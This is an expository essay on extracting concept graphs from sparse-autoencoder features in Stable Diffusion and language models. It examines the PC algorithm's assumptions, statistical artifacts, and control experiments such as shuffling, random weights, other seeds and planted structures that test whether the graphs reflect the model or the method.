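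A feature has a value at each point of a 64 × 64 grid over the picture. To build the table, the researchers averaged over the grid and listed the features with the highest averages for each of 10,000 samples. Each row of the table is a sample and each column is a feature at one timestep. An entry is 1 if the feature is on the sample's list and 0 otherwise:

| Sample | "Face" (899) | "Eye" (100) | "Mouth" (100) | "Wheel" (100) |
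|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat looking up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a cat asleep | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a parked car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The labels here are illustrative, since the real columns have only numbers. To name a feature, Kong, Xie and colleagues generated pictures from prompts about a concept and kept the features that consistently appeared on the lists. They then used the finished graph to find the features linked to these, and checked where in the picture each one was active. Using the graph to guide the naming of its own nodes makes it easier to find a sensible label for a wrong edge.

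The table doesn't record how strong a feature is or where it appears. A picture with a cat's face on the left and an eye on a poster on the right gets the same two 1s as a picture where the eye is in the cat's face.

### The PC algorithm on a face

The last step is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by connecting every pair of columns. It then removes the edge between any two columns that are independent, either on their own or given other columns. Finally, it adds arrowheads where the pattern of independence allows only one direction.

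Suppose that "face" has a 1 for 2,000 of the 10,000 samples. An eye is on the list for 80 per cent of these and a mouth for 70 per cent. Each is also on the list for 5 per cent of the other samples. If eyes and mouths are otherwise unrelated, the counts are:

| Group | Samples | Eye | Mouth | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| No face | 8,000 | 400 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
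| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,140 | 360 |

In the whole collection, "eye" and "mouth" occur together about three times as often as independence predicts, so a rule based on co-activation might link them. PC also compares them within each group, where the association disappears, so it removes the edge between them and leaves eye – face – mouth. The advantage of causal discovery over counting pairs is that it can remove such indirect links. It could also remove a link between birds and the moon if a feature for open sky explained why they occur together.

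The arrowheads are less certain. Three graphs fit the table equally well:

- eye ← face → mouth
- eye → face → mouth
- eye ← face ← mouth

PC therefore leaves both edges undirected. It rules out eye → face ← mouth, because that graph would make eyes and mouths independent in the whole collection and related only once we know whether there is a face. But the selection model gives this graph for a face.

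A defender of the selection model could reply that selection had already shaped the collection, because people rarely take pictures of isolated eyes or mouths. This would explain why eyes and mouths occur together, but PC assumes there was no such selection. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for selection and hidden causes, though it usually leaves more edges undetermined.

The order of the timesteps could supply the missing directions, but they would be the opposite of the selection model's. Stable Diffusion reaches timestep 899 before timestep 100, so within one run a face feature at 899 can affect an eye feature at 100, but not the reverse. An arrow from "eye" to "face" can therefore describe how faces form in the world, but not the order in which the model computed this face.

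### Whether the table meets the assumptions

PC finds the correct graph, though it may leave some edges undirected, if several assumptions hold. The true graph must have no cycles, and every common cause of two columns must itself be in the table. Given its direct causes, each variable must be independent of everything that is not its effect. Conversely, any independence in the data must follow from the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel out, an assumption called faithfulness. The tests of independence must also be reliable. Kong, Xie and colleagues state faithfulness as a standard assumption of their theory, but this does not establish that it holds for the table.

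The assumption about common causes is doubtful because the prompt is not a column. A prompt for a dog wearing a crown activates both the dog features and the crown features. Unless other columns capture everything relevant about the prompt, PC can leave an edge between "dog" and "crown" even if neither affects the other. The random noise a picture starts from is another missing common cause, because it affects where everything in the picture goes.

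The table also records the concepts imperfectly. Suppose "face" is left off the list for 400 of the 2,000 face pictures, because other features had higher averages or because a more specific feature absorbed it. The "no face" group now has 8,400 samples, including 720 with eyes, 680 with mouths and 244 with both. If eyes and mouths were independent within this group, only about 58 samples would have both. They are still associated, so PC keeps a false edge between "eye" and "mouth". Absorption can therefore add edges to this kind of graph, whereas it mostly removes edges from graphs based on co-activation.

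Each timestep has its own dictionary, so PC also cannot identify columns that stand for the same concept. A cat's face present at timestep 899 is usually still there at timestep 500. The link between a feature for the face at one stage and a feature for the middle of the face at the next may therefore reflect a part-whole relation or just the persistence of the same face.

Finally, the tests have little power for rare features. If two features are each on the lists of 1 per cent of 10,000 samples, independence predicts that they will share one sample. If the true rate is 50 per cent higher, the expected number rises only to 1.5, which is too small a difference to detect. If each feature is on 10 per cent of the lists, the same increase is from 100 to 150, a difference of more than five standard errors. Whether PC draws an edge therefore depends on how often the features make the lists as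 well as on how closely they are related.

### A correlation that comes from the length of the list

Every sample has the same number of 1s for each timestep, so if one feature takes a place on the list, another must lose its place. This makes the features negatively correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the entries for *n* equally common features at one timestep. Their sum is always *k*, the length of the list. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so

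$$0 = \text{Cov}\Big(x_i, \sum_j x_j\Big) = \text{Var}(x_i) + (n-1)\,\text{Cov}(x_i, x_j)$$

Dividing by the variance gives

$$\text{Corr}(x_i, x_j) = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

The correlation doesn't depend on the length of the list. With 20 features, it is −1/19, or about −0.053. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so the false correlation is about five standard errors from zero and a test would almost always detect it.

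Taking other features into account makes it worse. After conditioning on *m* of the remaining features, the partial correlation is

$$-\frac{1}{n-1-m}$$

For 20 features and *m* = 3, this is −0.063. PC would therefore find no set of features to condition on that removes the correlation, and could connect all 20 features to one another.

The real tables have many more features. Kong, Xie and colleagues found about 880 different features among the top five across 1,000 samples, and about 1,400 among the top ten. For *n* = 880, the correlation is about −0.001, a tenth of a standard error, so it would have almost no effect on the graph. This assumes that the features are about equally common. If nine of the ten places always went to the same 20 features, the correlation among those 20 would again be −0.053, however many rare features filled the tenth place. Other dictionaries contain a few very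 frequent features, so the feature frequencies in these lists would be worth checking.

The effect occurs only between features at the same timestep, because each timestep has its own list. It doesn't create links between unrelated features at different levels, and links between levels matter most in these graphs.

### What the graphs look like

In one published graph, feature 3556 at timestep 899 is active over a cat's entire face. It connects to features at timestep 500 for parts of the face, including feature 3044 for the center. At timestep 100, feature 3066 is active on the eyes and feature 762 on the mouth. A second graph divides a panda in the same way.

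Feature 1026 appears in both graphs. It covers the upper part of the cat's face and one component of the panda. It may represent something cats and pandas share, such as the top of a head, or it may respond to a region of the picture, since the main animal is often in the middle with its head near the top. Generating the same animals lower down or to one side would help distinguish these explanations.

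To check that higher levels are more global, Kong, Xie and colleagues measured how much of the picture the strongest feature covered. They then generated pictures from 10,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and removed the strongest feature at one timestep:

| Timestep | Share of the picture covered | Change after removal (LPIPS) | Similarity to the original (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
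| 899 | 53% | 0.220 | 0.903 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.020 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.002 | 0.999 |

DINO is an image model whose activations are used here to compare the content of two pictures. Removing a feature at timestep 899 changed the picture about 110 times as much as removing one at timestep 100, as measured by LPIPS.

The researchers interpret this as support for a hierarchy, but much of the difference would arise even without a hierarchy. A change at timestep 899 can alter almost every later step, while at timestep 100 the image is nearly finished. Removing a random direction of the same size would probably produce a similar trend. Without that comparison, the results show that early changes matter more, but not that early features represent more abstract concepts. The area measurements are less open to this objection. They show a clear difference between timesteps 899 and 500, but only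 a small one between 500 and 100.

### Steering the face and the eyes

Kong, Xie and colleagues then steered individual features, each at its own timestep. Steering the "full face" feature changed the structure of a cat's face and the pattern of its fur, while steering an "eye" feature changed only the shape and colour of the eyes.

They also combined features from different levels. In a picture of an iced drink, they steered one feature to produce a different cup and steered against another to remove the ice. In a picture of a dog with a crown, the high-level feature covered both the dog and the crown, while a mid-level feature covered only the crown. The graph for the dog picture describes the contents of that one picture, because a crown is not normally part of a dog.

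These edits are good evidence that some features control what their labels describe, but weaker evidence about the edges. Even if "full face" and "eye" were not linked, steering the first could change the whole face and steering the second could change only the eyes. Someone could also have found both features without running PC. Testing the link would require checking whether the effect of "full face" on the eyes goes through the "eye" feature.

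The comparison with ordinary steering has a similar limit. The researchers added a tabby pattern to cats, added mountains to landscapes, and replaced rocks with tree stumps. Their edited pictures had CLIP similarities to the originals of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.96 (1 means no measured difference), compared with 0.83, 0.83 and 0.95 for steering without the hierarchy. Their edits also matched the requested changes at least as well. However, the hierarchical method steers each feature only at its own timestep, and the researchers note that steering at every timestep can cause unwanted changes. The gain could therefore come entirely from steering at one timestep rather than from the edges.

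The edges could narrow the search for features to edit. For example, after finding a feature for a tree stump, someone who wants to change the stump's texture could search only the low-level features linked to that feature. Comparing this search with one through randomly chosen features would show how much the edges help.

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) report a test on a language model that depends more directly on a graph. They built graphs of features in GPT-2 Medium for three sets of reasoning questions and used them to choose interventions. These interventions scored 5.65 on their measure of downstream effect, compared with 1.03 for interventions chosen at random and 2.48 for those chosen by a ranking that used the dictionary but no graph. This suggests that the links help to find influential features, although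 it does not show that any particular link is correct.

### How many levels, and how many edges

The Stable Diffusion graphs have three levels because Kong, Xie and colleagues chose three timesteps. A fourth timestep would have added a fourth level, so the number of levels is not a finding.

Their test on Flux.1-Schnell, a newer image generator with 12 billion parameters, makes this dependence clear. Flux uses a transformer instead of the older type of network in Stable Diffusion, and it makes a picture in only four steps. The researchers trained dictionaries of 12,288 features with *K* = 20 at all four steps and again ran causal discovery across them. The test shows that the procedure can work on a different kind of network. But the same cat could have three levels in one model and four in the other simply because of the number of steps available, so comparing the number of levels does not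 show which model organises its concepts more deeply.

Kong, Xie and colleagues also steered both models against features for nudity. On the Ring-A-Bell test prompts, this reduced the share of pictures that a detector flagged from 88.10 to 1.05 per cent in Stable Diffusion and from 51.58 to 7.01 per cent in Flux.

The number of edges depends on *K*. The researchers retrained the dictionary at timestep 500 with *K* = 4 and *K* = 100 and drew the graphs again. With *K* = 100, the graph was dense and had many edges that made no sense. With *K* = 4, it was sparse and left much of the picture unexplained. They measured the difference on 100 pictures of pandas. Overlap is the average IoU of the areas where different features are active, and coverage is the share of the picture that the features cover together:

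| *K* | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 ± 0.128 | 26% ± 17 |
| 10 | 0.089 ± 0.079 | 48% ± 13 |
| 100 | 0.235 ± 0.132 | 37% ± 17 |

*K* = 10 has the lowest overlap and the highest coverage. If the ranges are standard deviations across the 100 pictures, its coverage is about ten standard errors higher than that of *K* = 4, but its overlap is only about 1.3 standard errors lower. *K* = 4 clearly covers too little and *K* = 100 clearly gives features that overlap too much, at least for pandas.

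Low overlap is a reasonable goal for a graph of parts, since an ear and a mouth should occupy different places, but a poor one for a graph of kinds. Features for "animal", "bear" and "panda" should all be active on the same panda, so a perfect is-a hierarchy would have an overlap close to 1. Choosing *K* for low overlap therefore favours part-whole graphs, the kind Kong, Xie and colleagues report finding.

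*K* could also change the number of edges just by affecting the statistical tests. The researchers use the same symbol for the number of active features and the length of each sample's list. If both rise from 4 to 100, the table has 25 times as many 1s for that timestep. Most features then become more common, and PC can detect much weaker associations between them, so a denser graph doesn't necessarily mean that the model has more connections between concepts.

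### How the researchers defend their assumptions

Kong, Xie and colleagues accept that their assumptions about the hidden process may not hold everywhere and that nobody can check them directly. They argue that sparsity is plausible because most concepts have only a few causes, just as language is structured and compressible. Enforcing sparsity produced readable hierarchies, whereas the unconstrained graphs were dense, and steering the features had the expected effects. They think these results support both the method and its assumptions.

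The argument from plausibility is reasonable for parts, because a face has only a handful of them and many also occur in other combinations. The argument is weaker for a picture's style, which can affect every part at once.

The argument from readability has a more serious problem, because a graph with few edges is easier to read whether or not it is correct. Keeping a random tenth of the dense graph's edges would also have made it look simpler. And since the researchers judged *K* = 10 the best setting partly by how the graphs looked, the graphs' appearance is not independent evidence for that setting. Steering provides better support because a mislabeled feature could easily have failed the test. But it supports the claim that the features control the pictures, which could be true even if the world did not meet the sparsity condition. Running the whole procedure on a network with random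 weights would show how much of the readable structure depends on training.

### The same procedure on text

The first version of *Beyond the Black Box* also applied the method to a language model, in an appendix that the revised version omits. Text has no noise levels, so Kong, Xie and colleagues used position in a passage instead. They reasoned that a language model has processed more text by the end of a passage and can compress it into more abstract concepts. For example, a sentence might describe a man who secretly buys balloons, sends coded messages and looks up cake recipes. Once the sentence mentions a surprise party for his sister, a single concept can summarise all three activities.

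Their second theorem, for discrete concepts in text, formalises this compression. It treats two states of a concept as one if they lead to the same predictions about the rest of the text. If the choice between "buying balloons" and "ordering balloons" made no difference to the rest of the text, the simplest concept would not distinguish them. Unlike the proof for pictures, this one works upwards from the words, recovering first the links and then how lower-level concepts combine.

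The experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. It divided each passage in the pile-10k dataset into three equal or nearly equal segments, then passed the first through the dictionary for layer 18, the second through layer 19's and the third through layer 20's. Finally, it ran the PC algorithm on the features from all three segments.

One graph had two high-level features, one for a humorous tone and one for the role of a dog in the story. Both were connected to a feature from the middle segment for pronouns and other references to individuals, which the researchers describe as a cause of both. Another graph had a "yell mode" at the top, for words in capital letters, with a feature for emphasis below it and three features for aspects of importance below that.

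The directions are easier to defend here than in the picture experiment. A language model processes text from beginning to end, so the middle of a passage can affect its activations at the end. But a feature may be active in the last segment because of the word there, without summarising anything that came before. Capital letters, for instance, are visible in a single word, so it's unclear why "yell mode" should be more abstract than "importance".

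Features in the top level also came from both a later part of the passage and a later layer, so either could explain how they differ from features in the lower levels. Using one layer's dictionary for all three segments would have separated the two effects and shown whether the same feature appeared at several levels. The appendix reports no steering to test whether changing the feature for references to individuals affects the humour. The labels are uncertain too, since the researchers describe feature 304 in one place as an aspect of importance and in another as representing entities mentioned throughout the text.

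## Controls that tell the model's structure from the method's

Some extraction procedures would produce sensible-looking graphs whatever the model had learned. The graphs extracted from Stable Diffusion look sensible, and controls can test whether that reflects the model or the procedure. The easiest control reuses existing activations, and the hardest requires training a new network on data with a known structure.

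### Shuffling the activations

The first control keeps the network and the dictionary unchanged but shuffles each feature's activations separately across the inputs, then redraws the graph with the same rule. Only edges that can be explained by how often each feature activates should remain.

If the original graph has 3,000 edges and the shuffled one has 60, about 2 per cent of the original edges could come from frequency alone, so the graph passes the control. If the shuffled graph has 2,500 edges, the rule mainly picks out common features.

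One could also test each edge against its own shuffled values, but the test would have to be very strict. A dictionary of 6,144 features has about 37.7 million ordered pairs. If unrelated pairs passed one time in a thousand, the graph would have about 38,000 false edges.

Simple shuffling also removes a pattern that the method imposes. A TopK dictionary keeps at most *K* features active on every input, but after shuffling some inputs have more than *K*. A stricter shuffle repeatedly picks two inputs and two features, with each feature active on a different one of the inputs, and swaps the features between the inputs. Every feature keeps its original frequency, and every input keeps its original number of active features. Correlations caused by the limit of *K* features per input then also appear in the control, where researchers can recognise them.

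*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to a comparison of two dictionaries. It counts a feature as new if its Jaccard overlap with every feature of an ordinary dictionary is below 0.1. But random sets of inputs, matched to each feature's frequency, often fell below 0.1 as well, so some of the features looked new only because they were rare.

An edge that passes this control joins two features that really occur together, but the control can't show why they do. For example, an edge from "field" to "cow" would pass.

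### A network with random weights

The next control replaces the trained network with an untrained copy, trains a new dictionary on the copy's activations and draws a new graph. If the graph changes greatly, training affected it. Anything that stays the same must come from the data, the design of the network or the extraction method.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on individual features. The paper's first title was "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", and the later one is a narrower claim about the scores. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

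- the trained model
- a copy with random weights throughout, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a copy with random weights except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token's vector

They trained TopK dictionaries with *K* = 32 on 100 million tokens. For 100 features from each dictionary, a language model wrote a label, then used the label to judge whether the marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

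Random networks can have readable features because a token enters the network as the same vector each time. Random weights preserve much of the information in that vector, so a dictionary can still find a feature for the word "lung". The noise version removes this consistency, which is why its labels fail.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features represent. They measured the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is low when one or two tokens account for most of the activation. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

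Heap and colleagues cite two earlier tests that found larger differences between trained and random networks, one using single-layer transformers and the other using chess models. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork need not correspond to a rare token in the input, so a network may have to learn it before a dictionary can find it.

These studies did not compare graphs, but their results suggest which graphs need this control most. An untrained network could have one feature for "lung" and another for "trachea", so the graph that Winnicki and colleagues built by counting over a textbook's sentences might keep some of its chapter structure with random weights. An is-a graph built by counting over tokens needs the control less, because it requires a "dog" feature that is active on the word "corgi", and random weights are unlikely to produce one. However, if the copy keeps its trained embeddings,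 related words may already have similar vectors.

### A dictionary with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one baseline, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder stayed random while the directions learned. In a third, called "soft-frozen", each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay at least 0.8.

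The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features per token. The reconstruction scores come from JumpReLU dictionaries, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. The editing scores come from BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep the largest feature activations across a batch of inputs. The editing test checks whether changing the features for "Paris" can alter one fact about the city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

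| Dictionary | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Labels for the soft-frozen BatchTopK features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

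The conclusion is fair, but the soft-frozen dictionary is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so a feature that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. That is far higher than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. The two strictly frozen dictionaries did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

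This control can be applied to a graph by drawing edges between the features of a frozen dictionary with the usual rule. If that graph scored as well as the original, a good score would not show that the dictionary had learned its nodes.

### Another seed

Dictionary training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Retraining on the same activations with a different seed shows whether the nodes and edges depend on those starting weights. If an edge disappears, it may belong to one of several possible ways of dividing up the activations. If it reappears, the starting weights did not cause it, but the training method still could have, because both runs share its biases.

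Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of one dictionary with those of the other, one to one, to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and only 30 per cent were in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

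Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one. Some of these had good labels, so a readable label does not guarantee that a node will reappear in another run. For example, a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases had a label score of 0.865, but the feature it was matched with in another run was unrelated (similarity about 0.10).

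The share varies with the setting. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features had matches in nearly all of them or almost none. The 75 per cent is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent figure, because the study compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary and a different model.

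Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency. Unstable features also represented surface details more often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their labels, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

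An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

These directions are also perpendicular and span the same space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis, so with a cut-off of 0.7 the two runs share no features. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where a classifier that learned to recognise the directions of unstable features in one run worked almost as well in another. This suggests that the unstable features occupy the same region each time. A graph could represent such a region as a single node instead of giving each unstable feature its own.

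Retraining a dictionary dozens of times takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single run can help predict which features are stable. A score based on these statistics ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.0 per cent for frequency alone. The score could help researchers flag doubtful nodes before drawing any edges.

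Having similar directions may also be too weak a test of whether two features match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing whether removing either of two matched features has the same effect on the output, and reporting how many pairs pass.

### Equal counts, different edges

Grandien and colleagues took the steady size of their graphs across three seeds as a sign of stable structure. The plain dictionary's graphs for CLIP had standard deviations of 42 nodes and 77 edges.

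But the node count would be about as steady if each run picked its nodes at random. About 34.5 per cent of the 6,144 features had a place in the graph. If each feature had independently had that chance, the standard deviation would have been

$$\sqrt{6144 \times 0.345 \times 0.655} \approx 37$$

which is close to the observed 42. Likewise, two random samples of a thousand people from the same city will contain about the same number of married people without containing the same couples.

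Edges are harder to reproduce than nodes because an edge can reappear in a second dictionary only if both of its nodes do. If 42 per cent of features are shared, and whether one node of an edge is shared is independent of whether the other is, only $0.42^2$, or about 18 per cent, of edges have both nodes in the second dictionary. If 30 per cent are shared, the figure is 9 per cent. The nodes are probably not independent, because general features that serve as parents may be more stable than average, but missing nodes alone could still prevent most edges from being reproduced.

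An edge can also vanish even when both of its features reappear in another run. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compared graphs whose edges estimate how strongly a feature in one layer affects the features in the next. Li trained eight pairs of dictionaries on Pythia-70M, six with different seeds and two with the same starting weights but a different order of data. When each run kept only its own active features, a graph transferred to another seed lost much of its content, and the lost part lay on features just below the TopK cut-off. Some edges therefore disappear because a feature's score is slightly too low, so comparisons should also include the scores before TopK sets them to zero.

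### Another size or number of active features

Changing the dictionary's size tests whether a relation depends on the level of detail. A larger dictionary should keep the broad relations and add more specific ones below them. If the broad relations disappear, the first graph may have depended on its dictionary's size, or the larger dictionary may have more absorption. Leask and colleagues have shown that no size gives a complete set of basic features, so some features will change with the size.

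Comparing only the arrows in two graphs is too strict. Suppose the small dictionary gives animal → dog, and the large one gives animal → mammal → dog. Both graphs place "animal" above "dog", but they share no arrows because the second omits the redundant arrow from "animal" to "dog". After matching the features, the comparison should therefore include all pairs connected by a path.

Larger dictionaries also reproduce less well. Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds shared fewer features as the dictionaries grew or as more features became active on each input, but shared more with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, after training on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable with *K* = 64, 56 per cent with *K* = 128 and almost none with *K* = 256. Comparisons between dictionary sizes should therefore use several seeds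 at each size, because with only one, a missing edge could be due to either the size or the seed.

### What each type of dictionary can find

The type of dictionary determines the shape of the region where a feature can be active. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that this limits which concepts it can find. A ReLU feature is active wherever

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

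which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose activations lie on a line and three concepts occupy the points 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU feature can separate 1 or 3 from the others, but no single feature can be active at 2 and inactive at both 1 and 3. JumpReLU has the same limit. TopK features compete for places, which allows more flexible regions, but TopK works best when concepts lie in different directions and have similar complexity.

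Hindupur and colleagues tested this with artificial clusters of points. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU each had a feature with a perfect F1 score for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others. For a cluster that no straight line could separate, neither scored above about 0.5. The researchers then made five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK could explain 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *K* exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. A fixed *K* may therefore give simple concepts more features than they need and complex ones too few.

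They also designed an alternative called SpaDE, which compares an input with a set of points, or prototypes:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert x - W_i \rVert^2\big)$$

Here $W_i$ is the prototype for feature *i*, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly activation falls with distance. Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and sets the lowest ones to zero. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and $\lambda = 2$, an input at 2.1 activates only the prototype at 2.

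Of four dictionary types compared on DINOv2 activations from ten classes of pictures, SpaDE had the best single features for the classes. In the other three, features for different classes were often active together, but in SpaDE this happened only for certain pairs. A co-activation graph of the same model would therefore have different edges depending on the dictionary.

The result does not show that SpaDE suits every graph, because Hindupur and colleagues studied mutually exclusive concepts, and a parent and child concept should be active together. SpaDE may work better for sibling concepts such as "corgi" and "poodle" than for a parent and child such as "dog" and "corgi", because a prototype for dogs in general could be far from any particular breed.

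Some concepts have no natural division into nodes. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle in a language model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to describe such a shape: with a few directions that combine to reach every point on it, or with separate points that mark places along it. The first might give no node for Tuesday, and the second might give none for the days as a group.

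### Other data

Researchers can change the data in three ways. Counting edges on a new sample tests whether an edge depends on a particular collection of pictures or texts. Training the dictionary on other activations tests whether the nodes depend on that collection. Only training the model itself on altered data can show directly that the model acquired a structure from its training data.

An edge that also appears in a very different sample is unlikely to be an artifact of the first sample. An edge missing from one sample is harder to interpret, since a collection without corgis can't show how "corgi" relates to "dog".

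The amount of data also affects the nodes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of features that matched the reference by the same two-part rule as Paulo and Belrose, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

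| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.42 | 2.20 |
| 25 million | 41.13 | 16.94 |
| 50 million | 47.26 | 28.86 |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 to 50 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have stopped changing. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. This suggests that the dictionaries began from the same random weights. If so, a different seed would probably lower the percentages further.

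The choice of data also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to cover the widest possible range of activations. The wide-ranging samples gave better label scores in 79 per cent of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. For Gemma, activation vectors in the wide-ranging 5-million-token samples were on average 28.8 per cent longer than in the full data. A less representative sample can therefore make the nodes easier to read.

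### Planting a known structure

All these controls compare one extraction with another. To test whether an extraction is correct, researchers can plant a structure and try to recover it.

The simplest approach plants features directly in artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and activated about 20 at a time. They gave each dictionary the correct feature count and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the nested dictionary recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

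When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance and recovered mainly the most frequent features. A graph built from such a dictionary could have few specific concepts, even though the planted data contained them.

The planted features were independent of one another, so the correct graph has no edges. The same data could also test a rule for drawing edges, because any edge the rule drew would be false. The artificial trees of Bussmann and colleagues test the opposite case, where the edges are known to exist.

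A planted test can also show that part of the truth is recoverable. Gerasimov and colleagues planted features confined to a few dimensions. Their dictionaries recovered the region containing them but not the individual features. A method that checked only for matching nodes would have missed this partial success.

Tests with artificial activations leave out the model. To include it, researchers can build a known structure into training data, train a model on the data and then look for the structure inside the model. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gave an early framework for doing this with diffusion models. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. Each of the eight combinations is a node in what the paper calls a concept graph, and an edge joins two combinations that differ in one property.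 The eight nodes and 12 edges form a cube.

They trained a diffusion model on four combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. (One passage of their paper calls the small circles blue, but their code, 001, stands for red.) Three of the four missing combinations differ from at least one training combination in only one property. The fourth, small blue triangles, differs from every training combination in at least two. The model learned to draw the three nearer combinations first.

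The ability to draw a new combination appeared suddenly because it depends on several skills at once. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size. If each score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.125 to 0.729.

This cube is not a hierarchy, since a large red circle is neither a kind nor a part of a small red circle. Okawa and colleagues also tested the finished pictures, whereas graph extraction uses activations. But one could adapt their framework to test extraction by adding prompts that name only "polygon" for both triangles and squares, which would introduce an is-a relation. Other prompts could use a made-up word for both circles and triangles. No reference hierarchy contains that word, so extracting it as the parent of "circle" and "triangle" would be good evidence that the method can recover what a model learned from its prompts.

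Hindupur and colleagues came closer to such a test with language. They trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar, then compared the dictionary's features with the known parts of speech. SpaDE had features with a perfect F1 score, while ReLU and JumpReLU did worse. This comparison scored only nodes, but a graph test must also score edges. If the planted hierarchy has 30 edges and a method returns 40, of which 24 are correct, its precision is 24/40 = 0.60 and its recall is 24/30 = 0.80.

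If a method recovers the hierarchy from artificial activations but not from the trained model, the model may have learned the data without representing the hierarchy, or it may represent the hierarchy in a form the dictionary cannot find. A linear probe for each planted concept would help to distinguish these cases. A method that works on a small artificial world may still fail on Stable Diffusion, which has far more concepts and less sharply defined ones.

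### Why agreement with WordNet is weak evidence

WordNet can influence an extraction in several ways, so it may not be an independent ground truth for real models. The researcher's list of concepts may come from WordNet, and the training data contain much of the same hierarchy.

The labelling model can also add structure that comes from the method, because it may give clear category names to features that don't fit a clear category. If it also judges whether the edges make sense, its training affects both the nodes and the edges.

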